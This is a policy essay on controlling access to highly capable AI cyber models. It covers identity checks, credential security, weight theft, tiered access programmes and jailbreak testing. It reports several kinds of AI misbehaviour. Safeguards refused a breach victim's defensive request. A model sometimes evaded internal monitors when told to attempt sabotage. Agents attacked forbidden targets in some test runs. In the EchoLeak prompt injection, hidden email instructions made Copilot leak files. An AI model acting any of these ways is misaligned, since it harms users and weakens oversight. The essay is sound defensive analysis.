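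The three American agencies recommend stronger identity verification and closer monitoring of subscriptions that send as much traffic as a large business, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A law that makes authorised resellers check their customers could also make them tell the provider, on request, which customer sent what. Unauthorised relays already break the provider's terms and would ignore that duty, so the law would have to require the provider to look for them.

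### How many honest customers a check refuses

Identity checks mostly affect honest customers. When OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in 2025, it said that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules, as Dataconomy reported.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are malicious. Its check stops 80 per cent of the malicious customers and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the honest ones, so it refuses 80 malicious customers and 9,999 honest ones. The chance that a refused customer is malicious is less than 1 per cent, because so few customers are malicious.

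Now suppose the provider checks only the 5,000 customers who apply for restricted functions, including 50 of the malicious customers. The check is as accurate as before.

| | Check everyone | Check applicants for restricted functions |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Malicious customers among them | 100 | 50 |
| Malicious customers stopped | 80 | 40 |
| Honest customers refused | 9,999 | About 50 |
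| Honest customers refused for each malicious one stopped | About 125 | About 1.2 |

The smaller check stops half as many attackers but refuses only about 1/200 as many honest people. With only 5,000 applicants, the provider could also check each one much more thoroughly, by telephoning employers or reading contracts. The other 50 malicious customers keep their ordinary accounts, so this approach makes sense only if the ordinary service doesn't provide the help that would do the most damage.

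The numbers are invented, and 80 per cent is probably too high for the restricted tier. People who apply for dangerous functions will include skilled criminals with false references and state employees with real ones. If the check stopped only 20 per cent of these attackers, it would catch ten and refuse about five honest applicants for each attacker caught. That ratio is still far better than 125 to one, but the provider would have approved 40 attackers.

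Repeated attempts would also weaken the check. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of passing on each try has about an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. This is the best argument for allowing each person only one verified account. But the same strictness hurts an honest applicant whose camera was blurry, so a fair rule would let people retry with the same identity but not switch to a new one.

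Mistakes would also affect some groups more than others. Someone with a current passport and a new phone will usually pass. A refugee whose documents have expired, or a researcher whose country the software handles badly, may fail every time. An average error rate of 1 per cent could include a rate of 20 per cent in a small group, so a regulator should ask for results by country and type of document, as well as the total.

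The Cato Institute opposes broad customer checks for AI but accepts that they may make sense in limited cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems. It argues that governments should first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices. Those measures would help against criminals the courts can reach, but would do less about a foreign intelligence service or a biological attack that later punishment could not undo.

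Its other objection applies even to a small tier. Officials may find it hard to separate risky from routine security work, and fear of AI-assisted hacking could lead them to restrict both. If the restricted tier in the example grew to 200,000 customers, 80 of them malicious, the same check would stop 64 attackers and refuse about 2,000 honest people, or about 31 for each attacker stopped. This would remove most of the advantage of checking fewer people, and a programmer who only wanted to fix her own code might have to show a passport.

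## Securing accounts, connections and stored models

Suppose Marta's security firm passes every check and the provider gives her access to the restricted hacking functions. Anyone who copies her API key can then use them, and the provider's records will attribute that use to Marta. Identity proofing can't prevent this because it ended when she enrolled. A legal minimum therefore also has to cover how customers and their software authenticate, who else may use a customer's access, and how quickly the provider can withdraw it. It needs separate controls against theft of the model itself, which doesn't require a customer's account.

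### Logins that a fake website cannot capture

Multi-factor login can fail when an attacker makes a convincing copy of the login page. Suppose Marta follows an emailed link to a copy of her provider's page and types in her password and the six-digit code from her phone. The fake page passes both to the real site within seconds, and the site logs the attacker in. The code would have stopped someone who had only her password, bought from a leak.

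A passkey protects an account against fake login pages. When a user sets one up, their phone or a small hardware device creates a linked pair of numbers, sends the public one to the provider and keeps the private one. At each login, the provider sends a new random message, the browser adds the address of the site being visited, and the device signs both with the private number. The provider accepts the signature only if it covers that message and the provider's own address. A fake page has a different address, so the provider would reject any signature it passed on. OpenAI already requires hardware-backed passkeys for its trusted cyber scheme.

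Attackers then look for ways around the login. Malware on Marta's laptop can copy the small file that keeps her logged in, and the attacker can use it to get into her account without logging in. He can also phone the provider's help desk, claim to be Marta with a lost phone, and ask for a reset. If support staff will replace a passkey after a phone call, this is easier than getting past the passkey itself. A rule that requires passkeys should therefore also cover how long a session lasts and how customers recover an account.

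### Keys that are worth less to a thief

A program running unattended cannot touch a hardware device, so it identifies itself with a digital key. Thieves find these keys in published code, on badly protected servers and in data stolen from other companies. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had gathered customers' keys to its OpenAI service and sold access to the service and software for bypassing its filters. Some buyers used the service to make sexual images of celebrities.

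Providers have several ways to make a stolen key less useful.

| Control | Attack it answers | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Short life: the key expires after days, or after an hour | Resale or later use of a stolen key | Immediate use, and theft of whatever renews the key |
| Scope: the key opens only named models and functions, up to a spending limit | Use of a chatbot's key to write attack code | Theft of a key that has the right scope |
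| Device binding: the key works only alongside a private number held in the customer's hardware | Use of a copied key on another machine | An attacker who controls the customer's machine |
| Network binding: the provider refuses requests from unlisted addresses | Use of a copied key from elsewhere | An attacker inside the customer's network |
| Revocation: the provider can cancel a key at once | Continued use after someone notices the theft | Everything the thief did before that |

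Short-lived keys help more against slow thieves than fast ones. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average. With such a key, the ShinyHunters affiliates who used one victim's key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week, unless they could also steal each replacement. But in another of those break-ins, attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud in about three hours. A randomly timed theft of a seven-day key has only about a 2 per cent chance of leaving the thief less time than that. A one-hour key would leave 30 minutes on average, which is a good reason for Anthropic to move its security customers from weekly keys to short-lived credentials.

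Thieves can also steal the means of renewing those credentials. Hurel and colleagues describe a theft that Google's threat analysts reported in August 2025. Attackers took tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot, which businesses connect to their Salesforce customer databases. Some were refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new short-lived tokens when the old ones expire. The attackers copied large volumes of customer data and searched it for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud. A law that limited only the life of the short-lived tokens would have left the refresh tokens working.

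A leaked key may keep working until someone revokes it. In 2025, an xAI employee left a key in public code, exposing dozens of private and unreleased models. The security firm GitGuardian warned him on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. A minimum standard could set a deadline for cancelling a key after a credible warning. An outside researcher who reports a leaked key can easily check whether the deadline is met by testing how long the key keeps working.

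These controls all place some burden on the customer. Network binding is simple for a bank with fixed addresses but inconvenient for a consultant who works on trains. Short-lived credentials need an identity system, which a two-person firm may not have. A longer-lived key with a narrow scope and a low spending limit might be enough for customers without access to restricted functions.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a vendor

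In April 2026, a small group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes them as members of a private Discord channel. They used the credentials of one member, an Anthropic contractor. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that the contractor had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation on behalf of an outside company.

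The group still had to find the model online. It guessed the address from the names of Anthropic's earlier models and from details leaked in a breach of Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to give AI companies feedback. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to LiteLLM, a compromised open-source tool. So a flaw in a third-party tool used by Mercor helped the group find Anthropic's most restricted model.

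The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and Tom's Hardware says this was to avoid Anthropic's attention. If these reports are right, a classifier for dangerous requests would have found nothing to flag. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment, but The Decoder reports that a source claimed the group had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models. Most of the public information comes from Bloomberg's source and Anthropic, neither of which is neutral.

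A stricter identity check would not have helped, because the contractor was a real person with a real job. A passkey protects an account only when its holder wants to keep outsiders out, and the contractor apparently did not. Limiting the contractor's credentials to the models the contract covered would have helped more, because guessing another model's address would not have given access to it. Device binding would have made the access harder to share, since friends elsewhere would have needed the contractor's own machine or someone willing to pass their requests through it.

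The episode also weakens the evidence for restricted previews drawn from one criminal's repeated failure to reach an unreleased Claude model. These hobbyists succeeded on the first day because they already knew an insider. Each organisation on the list brings its own staff, contractors and software suppliers.

Hurel and colleagues recommend several controls for outside testers that would also suit vendors. The developer and the tester would agree on a security assessment before access begins, and the tester would get only the access its task requires. Credentials would expire automatically, and someone would check for dormant accounts after a contract ends. They single out lingering access and stolen credentials because both make every other risk worse. They also warn that access to the computers that run the model is the hardest to detect and revoke.

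Their purpose is to make outside testing easier, however, and a heavy security standard could make it harder. A university group that only sends questions to a public model cannot afford the precautions of a company that handles the model's internals. If both had to meet the same standard, the university group would probably stop testing, and developers would face less independent scrutiny.

### How card companies and browsers retired old encryption

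Legislators can learn from three earlier mandates for securing connections and accounts. The most successful removed outdated versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website.

When two machines open an encrypted connection, they first agree on a version of the protocol. For years most servers accepted old versions so that visitors with old software could still connect. In 2014 researchers at Google described an attack, called POODLE, that exploited this. An attacker who could interfere with the network made the browser's first connection attempts fail, so that it fell back to SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS from 1996. The attacker could then recover the cookie that kept the user logged in. The attack worked even if both sides supported a newer version, as long as both still accepted SSL 3.0.

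The card industry acted first, through a security council whose rules bind shops and payment companies by contract. In April 2015 the council declared that SSL and early TLS no longer counted as strong encryption and gave companies until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on them. Later that year it moved the deadline to 30 June 2018 because many merchants depended on old equipment. Payment terminals could keep using the old versions if their owners showed that the known attacks did not work on those terminals.

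In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. At the time, Google saw the old versions in only 0.5 per cent of Chrome's encrypted connections, and Apple in less than 0.36 per cent of Safari's. Even so, in March 2020 the monitoring company Netcraft counted more than 850,000 websites that still relied on them. Mozilla briefly restored support that month to keep government health sites reachable during the pandemic. In July, Chrome began using a full-page warning to block sites that relied on the old versions.

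These percentages measure how far the old versions had disappeared, not how many thefts their removal prevented. Nor can anyone separate the effect of the card rules from that of the ordinary replacement of old computers. But the mandate clearly achieved its technical aim, for three reasons. The replacement, TLS 1.2, had existed since 2008, and anyone could test a server from outside in seconds. Most importantly, four companies controlled the browsers that most people used, so a site that ignored the change lost its visitors.

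An AI provider can enforce an upgrade even more easily than a browser maker can, because every request for its model arrives at its own servers. It can refuse an old type of key or a weak login from a chosen date, and the customer has to upgrade or leave. The TLS precedent therefore supports a rule to protect against thieves who copy credentials or interfere with connections. But a deadline that ignores old equipment will probably slip, and a mandate is much easier to enforce when a good replacement is already widely used. Passkeys are widely used on phones, but device-bound keys are less common in small firms' software.

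### Why robocalls came to carry valid signatures

American telephone companies had to deal with callers who could display any number on the recipient's screen, so a fraudster could appear to be calling from a bank or from the house next door. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required carriers to introduce caller authentication under the STIR/SHAKEN standards.

The system works in three steps, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal by the US telecoms regulator:

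1. The carrier that puts the call onto the network writes a short record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade, and signs it.
2. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
3. The receiving carrier looks up the signer's public key, checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block or label the call.

The grade shows how much the signing carrier knows about its customer. An A means the carrier knows who the customer is and that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows only who the customer is, and a C means it knows neither, as when a call comes in from abroad. To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities and must renew it regularly.

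The largest carriers had to comply by June 2021, and the last major deadline was 30 June 2023, according to GSMA's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN gap* (2023). *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026), issued by the FCC commissioner in May 2026, put deployment at roughly five years. Yet only 54.8 per cent of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). This was the highest share the company had measured, up from 44.4 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its figures come from hundreds of carriers that use it.

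Much of the gap is technical, because the signatures work only on internet-based networks and many small carriers still run older ones. The telecoms data company TNS (2026) found that carriers signed 85 per cent of the traffic between the seven largest companies in 2025 but only 17.5 per cent of the traffic between smaller ones, and robocallers can hide in the unsigned traffic.

Signed calls include robocalls too. In August 2026, 1.6 per cent of calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 7.8 per cent of calls with a C. A call with an A is therefore less likely to be a robocall than one with a C, but it can still be one. TransNexus also found that the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71 per cent of the calls they signed, down from 88.1 per cent in December, though the ten may not have been the same companies. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall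 Report* (2026) accordingly notes less confidence that a call with an A is legitimate.

Carriers grade their own paying customers, so a careless or dishonest carrier has reason to be generous. Even when an A grade is accurate, the signature confirms only the caller's right to use the number and can't show whether the call is honest. A robocaller can rent a telephone number, and his carrier can then truthfully confirm that he has the right to use it.

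It does make careless carriers easier to find, because their names are on the record. The FCC now wants to use this, and in May 2026 it proposed to define the grades in its own rules, prohibit unjustified ones, close exemptions and cut off carriers that let illegal calls through. Carriers must already take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies handing them calls are not sending large volumes of illegal traffic.

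For AI, the closest counterpart to such a carrier is a reseller that tells the provider it has checked its customers. The provider sees a valid key and the reseller's assurance, but the reseller earns money from each customer it approves. A rule that only required resellers to vouch for their customers would encourage the same grade inflation. The provider or a regulator would have to record how often each reseller's approved customers misuse the model, and stop accepting assurances from the resellers with the worst records. This lesson hardly applies to stolen keys, which the provider can check for itself.

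### What strong authentication did for payments

The EU's second payment services directive, PSD2, made banks use two independent proofs, such as a password and a registered phone, for many electronic payments. This requirement is known as strong customer authentication. For online payments, the approval code also has to match the amount and the recipient, so a thief who intercepts the code for a €40 purchase cannot use it to send himself €4,000. The requirement took effect in September 2019, though supervisors delayed enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020.

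The latest joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that fraud cost about €2 in every €100,000 of payments from 2022 to 2024 (EBA, 2025). The rate stayed about the same, while the total value of fraud rose from €3.4 billion to €4.2 billion. Payments with strong authentication generally had less fraud, especially card payments. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication.

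That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because payments to sellers on other continents would attract more fraud even under identical rules. The law firm PwC Legal attributes 30 per cent of fraudulent card payments by value to them. A comparison within Europe understates the effect, because banks may skip strong authentication for payments they consider low-risk, and the payments that do go through it are therefore riskier to begin with. Only about 40 per cent of card payments went through strong authentication, mainly because of such exemptions, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*.

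Results for bank transfers were less encouraging. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) notes that fraud rates can even be higher for transfers with strong authentication. This may be partly because riskier payments are selected for strong authentication, but criminals have also changed their methods. Instead of stealing a customer's password, they phone her, pretend to be her bank's fraud department and persuade her to approve the transfer, so both proofs of identity are genuine. Losses on transfers reached €2.2 billion in 2024, and customers bore about 85 per cent of them, mostly because of such scams. By late 2026 criminals were routinely combining impersonation, malware and the abuse of genuine authentication, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* (2026), a summary of a European Payments Council study.

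So the requirement worked against the thieves it was designed to stop, outsiders with stolen card numbers, but thieves then learned to trick customers into making the payments themselves. This is a good argument for requiring strong login on AI accounts, but it also suggests that attackers will turn to tricking employees, since an employee who approves a login because a caller claimed to be from IT has still authenticated correctly.

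Attackers can also exploit AI systems without deceiving a person. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Hurel and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot in 2025. When Copilot processed an outside email containing hidden instructions, it could leak the user's private files to the attacker's server, even though the user had logged in properly and the connection was secure. An authenticated channel proves which account sent a request, but not whether an outsider's instructions prompted it.

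Payment law suggests a partial remedy, tying each approval to the specific action the customer is approving. Before a model runs an exploit, the provider could show Marta the target's address and ask her to confirm it with her passkey. If an injected instruction had changed the target, she would have a chance to notice. But she would stop reading the confirmations if she got fifty a day, so the provider should require them only for the few actions that could do real damage.

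The European mandate also left gaps for exempt payments and sales abroad. An AI provider has fewer such gaps because it can require the same login from customers in every country, but it cannot secure another company's model.

### Stealing the model itself

None of these controls stops a thief who copies the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

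Most thieves would have to send a stolen model over a network, so limiting outbound bandwidth can slow them down. At one gigabit a second, sending a terabyte takes a little over two hours. If the servers that hold the weights can send out only ten megabits a second, it takes more than nine days, and someone may notice in that time. The limit is practical because a chatbot's answers are short pieces of text. But it has to apply to those servers rather than to the service as a whole, since a popular service's total traffic is large enough to hide a slow leak.

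Hurel and colleagues also list keeping weights in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that even the computer's administrator cannot read. Their other measures include giving outside testers an environment that allows no exports, recording what people do there, and screening staff. Ordinary requests may also leak parts of a model. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues recovered part of a commercial model by querying it, though far from a working copy.

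The usual standard for measuring this security comes from RAND, an American research institute. In 2024, RAND's Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
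| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

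RAND's security levels are defined by the attacks a developer can withstand, so completing a checklist doesn't prove that a developer has reached one. A developer can adopt every measure RAND suggests for level 3 and still have its weights stolen by a disgruntled employee. Testing helps at the lower levels, where a company can hire ten experienced people for several months to try to steal the weights, but nobody can realistically simulate a billion-dollar operation by a foreign state. Nevo and his colleagues thought that level 5 would require help from governments and research that nobody had yet done.

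### What developers claim to withstand

Developers' public claims in 2025 mostly went no higher than about level 3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, it introduced a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic said the standard should protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It did not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its promise so that it no longer included protection against every employee with access to systems that process the weights.

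Other companies promised less or described their security differently. In August 2025, xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor". Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its 2025 framework. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were not claims about the security Google had already achieved.

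In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to defend on its own against the most capable state thieves. The decision fits RAND's view that level 5 needs help from governments. It also means that developers are least willing to promise to prevent theft by the state groups most able to misuse a model with strong hacking skills.

Strict customer checks are still useful even if states can steal the weights. A spy agency that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, so novices and ransomware sellers would still have to get access through the provider. A public leak like LLaMA's would let anyone use the model without passing the checks. An access rule therefore depends most on stopping thieves who would publish or sell what they took. These are largely criminals, activists and insiders, the attackers level 3 is meant to stop. If the minimum for a model as capable as Mythos Preview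 were below that level, a well-funded criminal group could expect to be able to steal the weights, and anyone who got them from the group could bypass the customer checks.

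## Restricting dangerous functions and monitoring their use

Marta's security firm now has an approved account and keys that expire within an hour. When she asks the model to turn a flaw in a client's web server into a working attack, the provider still has to decide whether to help. With function gating, the provider decides most such cases in advance by disabling the most dangerous kinds of help by default.

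### How a provider withholds a function

A provider can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The refusal then applies wherever people use the model, including in products that other companies build on it, but the provider cannot easily lift it for one customer.

A classifier is easier to adjust because it is separate from the model. The provider can let Marta's requests through while blocking the same kind of request from everyone else. Checking answers as well as requests helps because a request that looks harmless sometimes produces a dangerous answer.

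A provider can also send a flagged request to a weaker model. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, passed certain questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the older Opus 4.8. A student whose ordinary biology question is flagged gets an answer instead of a refusal. But rerouting works only if the weaker model is fairly safe, and the criminals in Anthropic's misuse report got plenty of help from Opus models.

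The most elaborate option is to train a separate, more permissive model and give it only to approved customers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much difference this makes by comparing how often each model complied with a set of advanced hacking requests that OpenAI put together.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
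| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the outer filters off for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier permissive model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, its successor | 95.0% |

Turning off the filters barely changed the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training still made it refuse. A law that required classifiers but ignored training would not have covered the main safeguard in this test. However, the requests were extreme, so approved defenders may notice a bigger difference in everyday work. The test is also OpenAI's own, and it measured whether the models would help, not how good the help was.

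### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. Individuals who verified their identity faced fewer blocks on security work, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. Approved users were still barred from stealing data, making malware or testing systems without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws.

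In April, OpenAI added higher access tiers and made GPT-5.4-Cyber available at the highest. This model refused less and could analyse a compiled program without its source code, which helps an analyst work out what a suspicious file does. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that entry criteria should be objective and increasingly automated because nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

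The first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber were vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up to support the programme, eight of them banks or investment firms. OpenAI also gave the model to CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testers, so they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

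By May the scheme had three levels. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had standard safeguards, and verified defenders could get more help with tasks such as analysing malware and checking repairs. At the third level, a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would also help with authorised attacks, such as penetration tests, in which a company pays someone to break into its own network. OpenAI offered it first to defenders of critical infrastructure.

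OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the first version of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT‑5.5, not much more capable. Limiting access to this top tier therefore restricted permissions more than capabilities. Anyone who found a good jailbreak for GPT‑5.5 could have got much of the same help without applying for access.

### Daybreak and the limits on GPT-6 Astra

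In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers of Daybreak, its security product. The Blue tier gives users general models that refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as investigating a break-in. The Red tier adds models that OpenAI trained for authorised attacks and for research into new flaws.

An applicant describes its organisation, its security work and what it wants to do with the model. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Buying a commercial contract does not guarantee access to either tier. Although OpenAI prefers objective criteria, assessing whether an applicant can strengthen wider security leaves a lot to judgement, and a large bank can meet this criterion more easily than Marta's two-person firm.

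OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra because of its Critical rating for cyber. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), only a small group of testers got the model's full hacking functions before its release in September 2026. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. In one cyber evaluation, Astra complied with 8.5 per cent of requests, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

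OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This takes less work than vetting every user, but it depends on identifying high-risk users before they get the help they want.

By late 2026 the tiers worked differently for different models.

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
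| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the customer's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

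Top-tier access to a model such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, would be very useful to an impostor as well as to an honest researcher. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that the model completed 95 per cent of the tasks in a test of attacks on remote systems, while Astra with Blue access refused them all.

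OpenAI also placed a vulnerable but forbidden target within the model's reach to test whether it would keep to its assignment. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the target alone in 99.93 per cent of runs, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The failure rate fell from about one run in 18 to one in 1,400. This restraint protects outsiders from stray attacks by an honest customer's agent, but it does little if the customer lies about having permission to attack a target.

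OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That figure does not show how many have access to Daybreak Red. Organisations without their own specialists can hire an approved security firm to use the restricted models for them, under an OpenAI partner programme.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

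Anthropic began with a much smaller group of about 50 organisations. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a set of launch partners and roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026). In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security standards.

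Anthropic looked for members whose software many others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners used the model to find over 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and checking, reporting and repairing those flaws became the slow part of the work.

So the programme did a lot of good with few members, and a short list is easier to vet. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and two hundred members are at most 0.2 per cent of that number. Anthropic also declined to name the organisations it added, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge how well it chose.

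Anthropic has since moved towards granting access by application and in tiers. It now releases its strongest models in pairs, with Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, whereas OpenAI's cyber models have had extra training. Anthropic says the Cyber Verification Program went from one level of access to three with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Business customers can apply for any level, but individuals can get only the one called Defense.

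Some requests stay blocked at every level. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives ransomware and large-scale data theft as examples, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to need help with them. A ban like this is the easiest part of gating to write into law, since the provider doesn't have to judge the customer. It is also the narrowest part, because most of what an attacker needs has legitimate uses too.

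### When gating blocks the defenders

During the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, but the models refused because their safeguards treated the victim as a possible attacker. Forlini reports that this is why Hugging Face turned to an open-weight Chinese model.

Some security researchers make the same complaint about Daybreak Blue, saying its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA. These researchers have an interest in wider access, but the disadvantage is real wherever an open-weight model can do the job. It is smaller for work that only the strongest closed models can do, because attackers have no substitute for those models either.

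Both companies let approved users contest a block. Anthropic (2026) told one applicant that customers can send the details through a form and that its staff review the case. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. These procedures are reasonable for a penetration test planned for next month, but too slow for a company in the middle of a three-hour break-in.

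A law that requires providers to restrict dangerous functions could also require them to provide emergency help. Providers would have to vet organizations such as hospitals and banks beforehand, because an attacker could easily pose as a victim and request help just as urgently.

### How the safeguards held up against testers

Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly every forbidden question. This is more dangerous than getting a single answer by luck, because someone building a weapon needs correct answers to many questions.

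*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the most detailed public test. The classifiers protected a Claude model against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. But this version refused far too many harmless requests to be fit for ordinary customers.

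Anthropic then built a version that it could afford to run. This version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed about 24 per cent more computing. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, it cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic opened a public demonstration in February 2025, and 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it over a week. Four of them passed every stage, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in rewards.

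AISI's professional testers have had more success. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For biological misuse, this took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

Seven hours is a serious obstacle for a novice, who lacks the skill and may lose their account while learning, but it is only one person's working day for a state group. These results support using classifiers against low-skilled users, but give little reason to expect them to stop a well-funded team. The tests also concerned biology and chemistry, where forbidden questions are fairly easy to tell from ordinary ones. This is harder in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things.

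Providers fixed weaknesses that testers found. After government testers reported a universal jailbreak in 2025, Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. OpenAI said that more than a dozen AISI reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards led to engineering fixes and further training of its classifiers. With Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked.

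Keeping a model on the provider's servers has the advantage that the provider can repair its safeguards, but people have to keep looking for weaknesses. A legal minimum that required only a filter would treat a model whose safeguards testers got past in ten minutes the same as one that took them seven hours. A better minimum would require repeated tests by outside experts, a record of the hours they needed, and a deadline for repairs.

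### Monitoring after access

Once Marta has access, the provider can compare what she does with what she said she would do. Automated systems search the provider's stored records for signs of misuse. If they find any, the provider can ask her about it or block certain functions before resorting to suspending her account.

The most useful evidence of misuse may be spread over several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about remote access or security tools. Each question is ordinary on its own. An attacker can also divide the questions among several accounts, so the provider has to look for accounts that seem to belong together.

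Agents give monitors more to check because they take actions as well as answer questions. When Astra uses tools for outside customers, OpenAI checks every request for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to attempt sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

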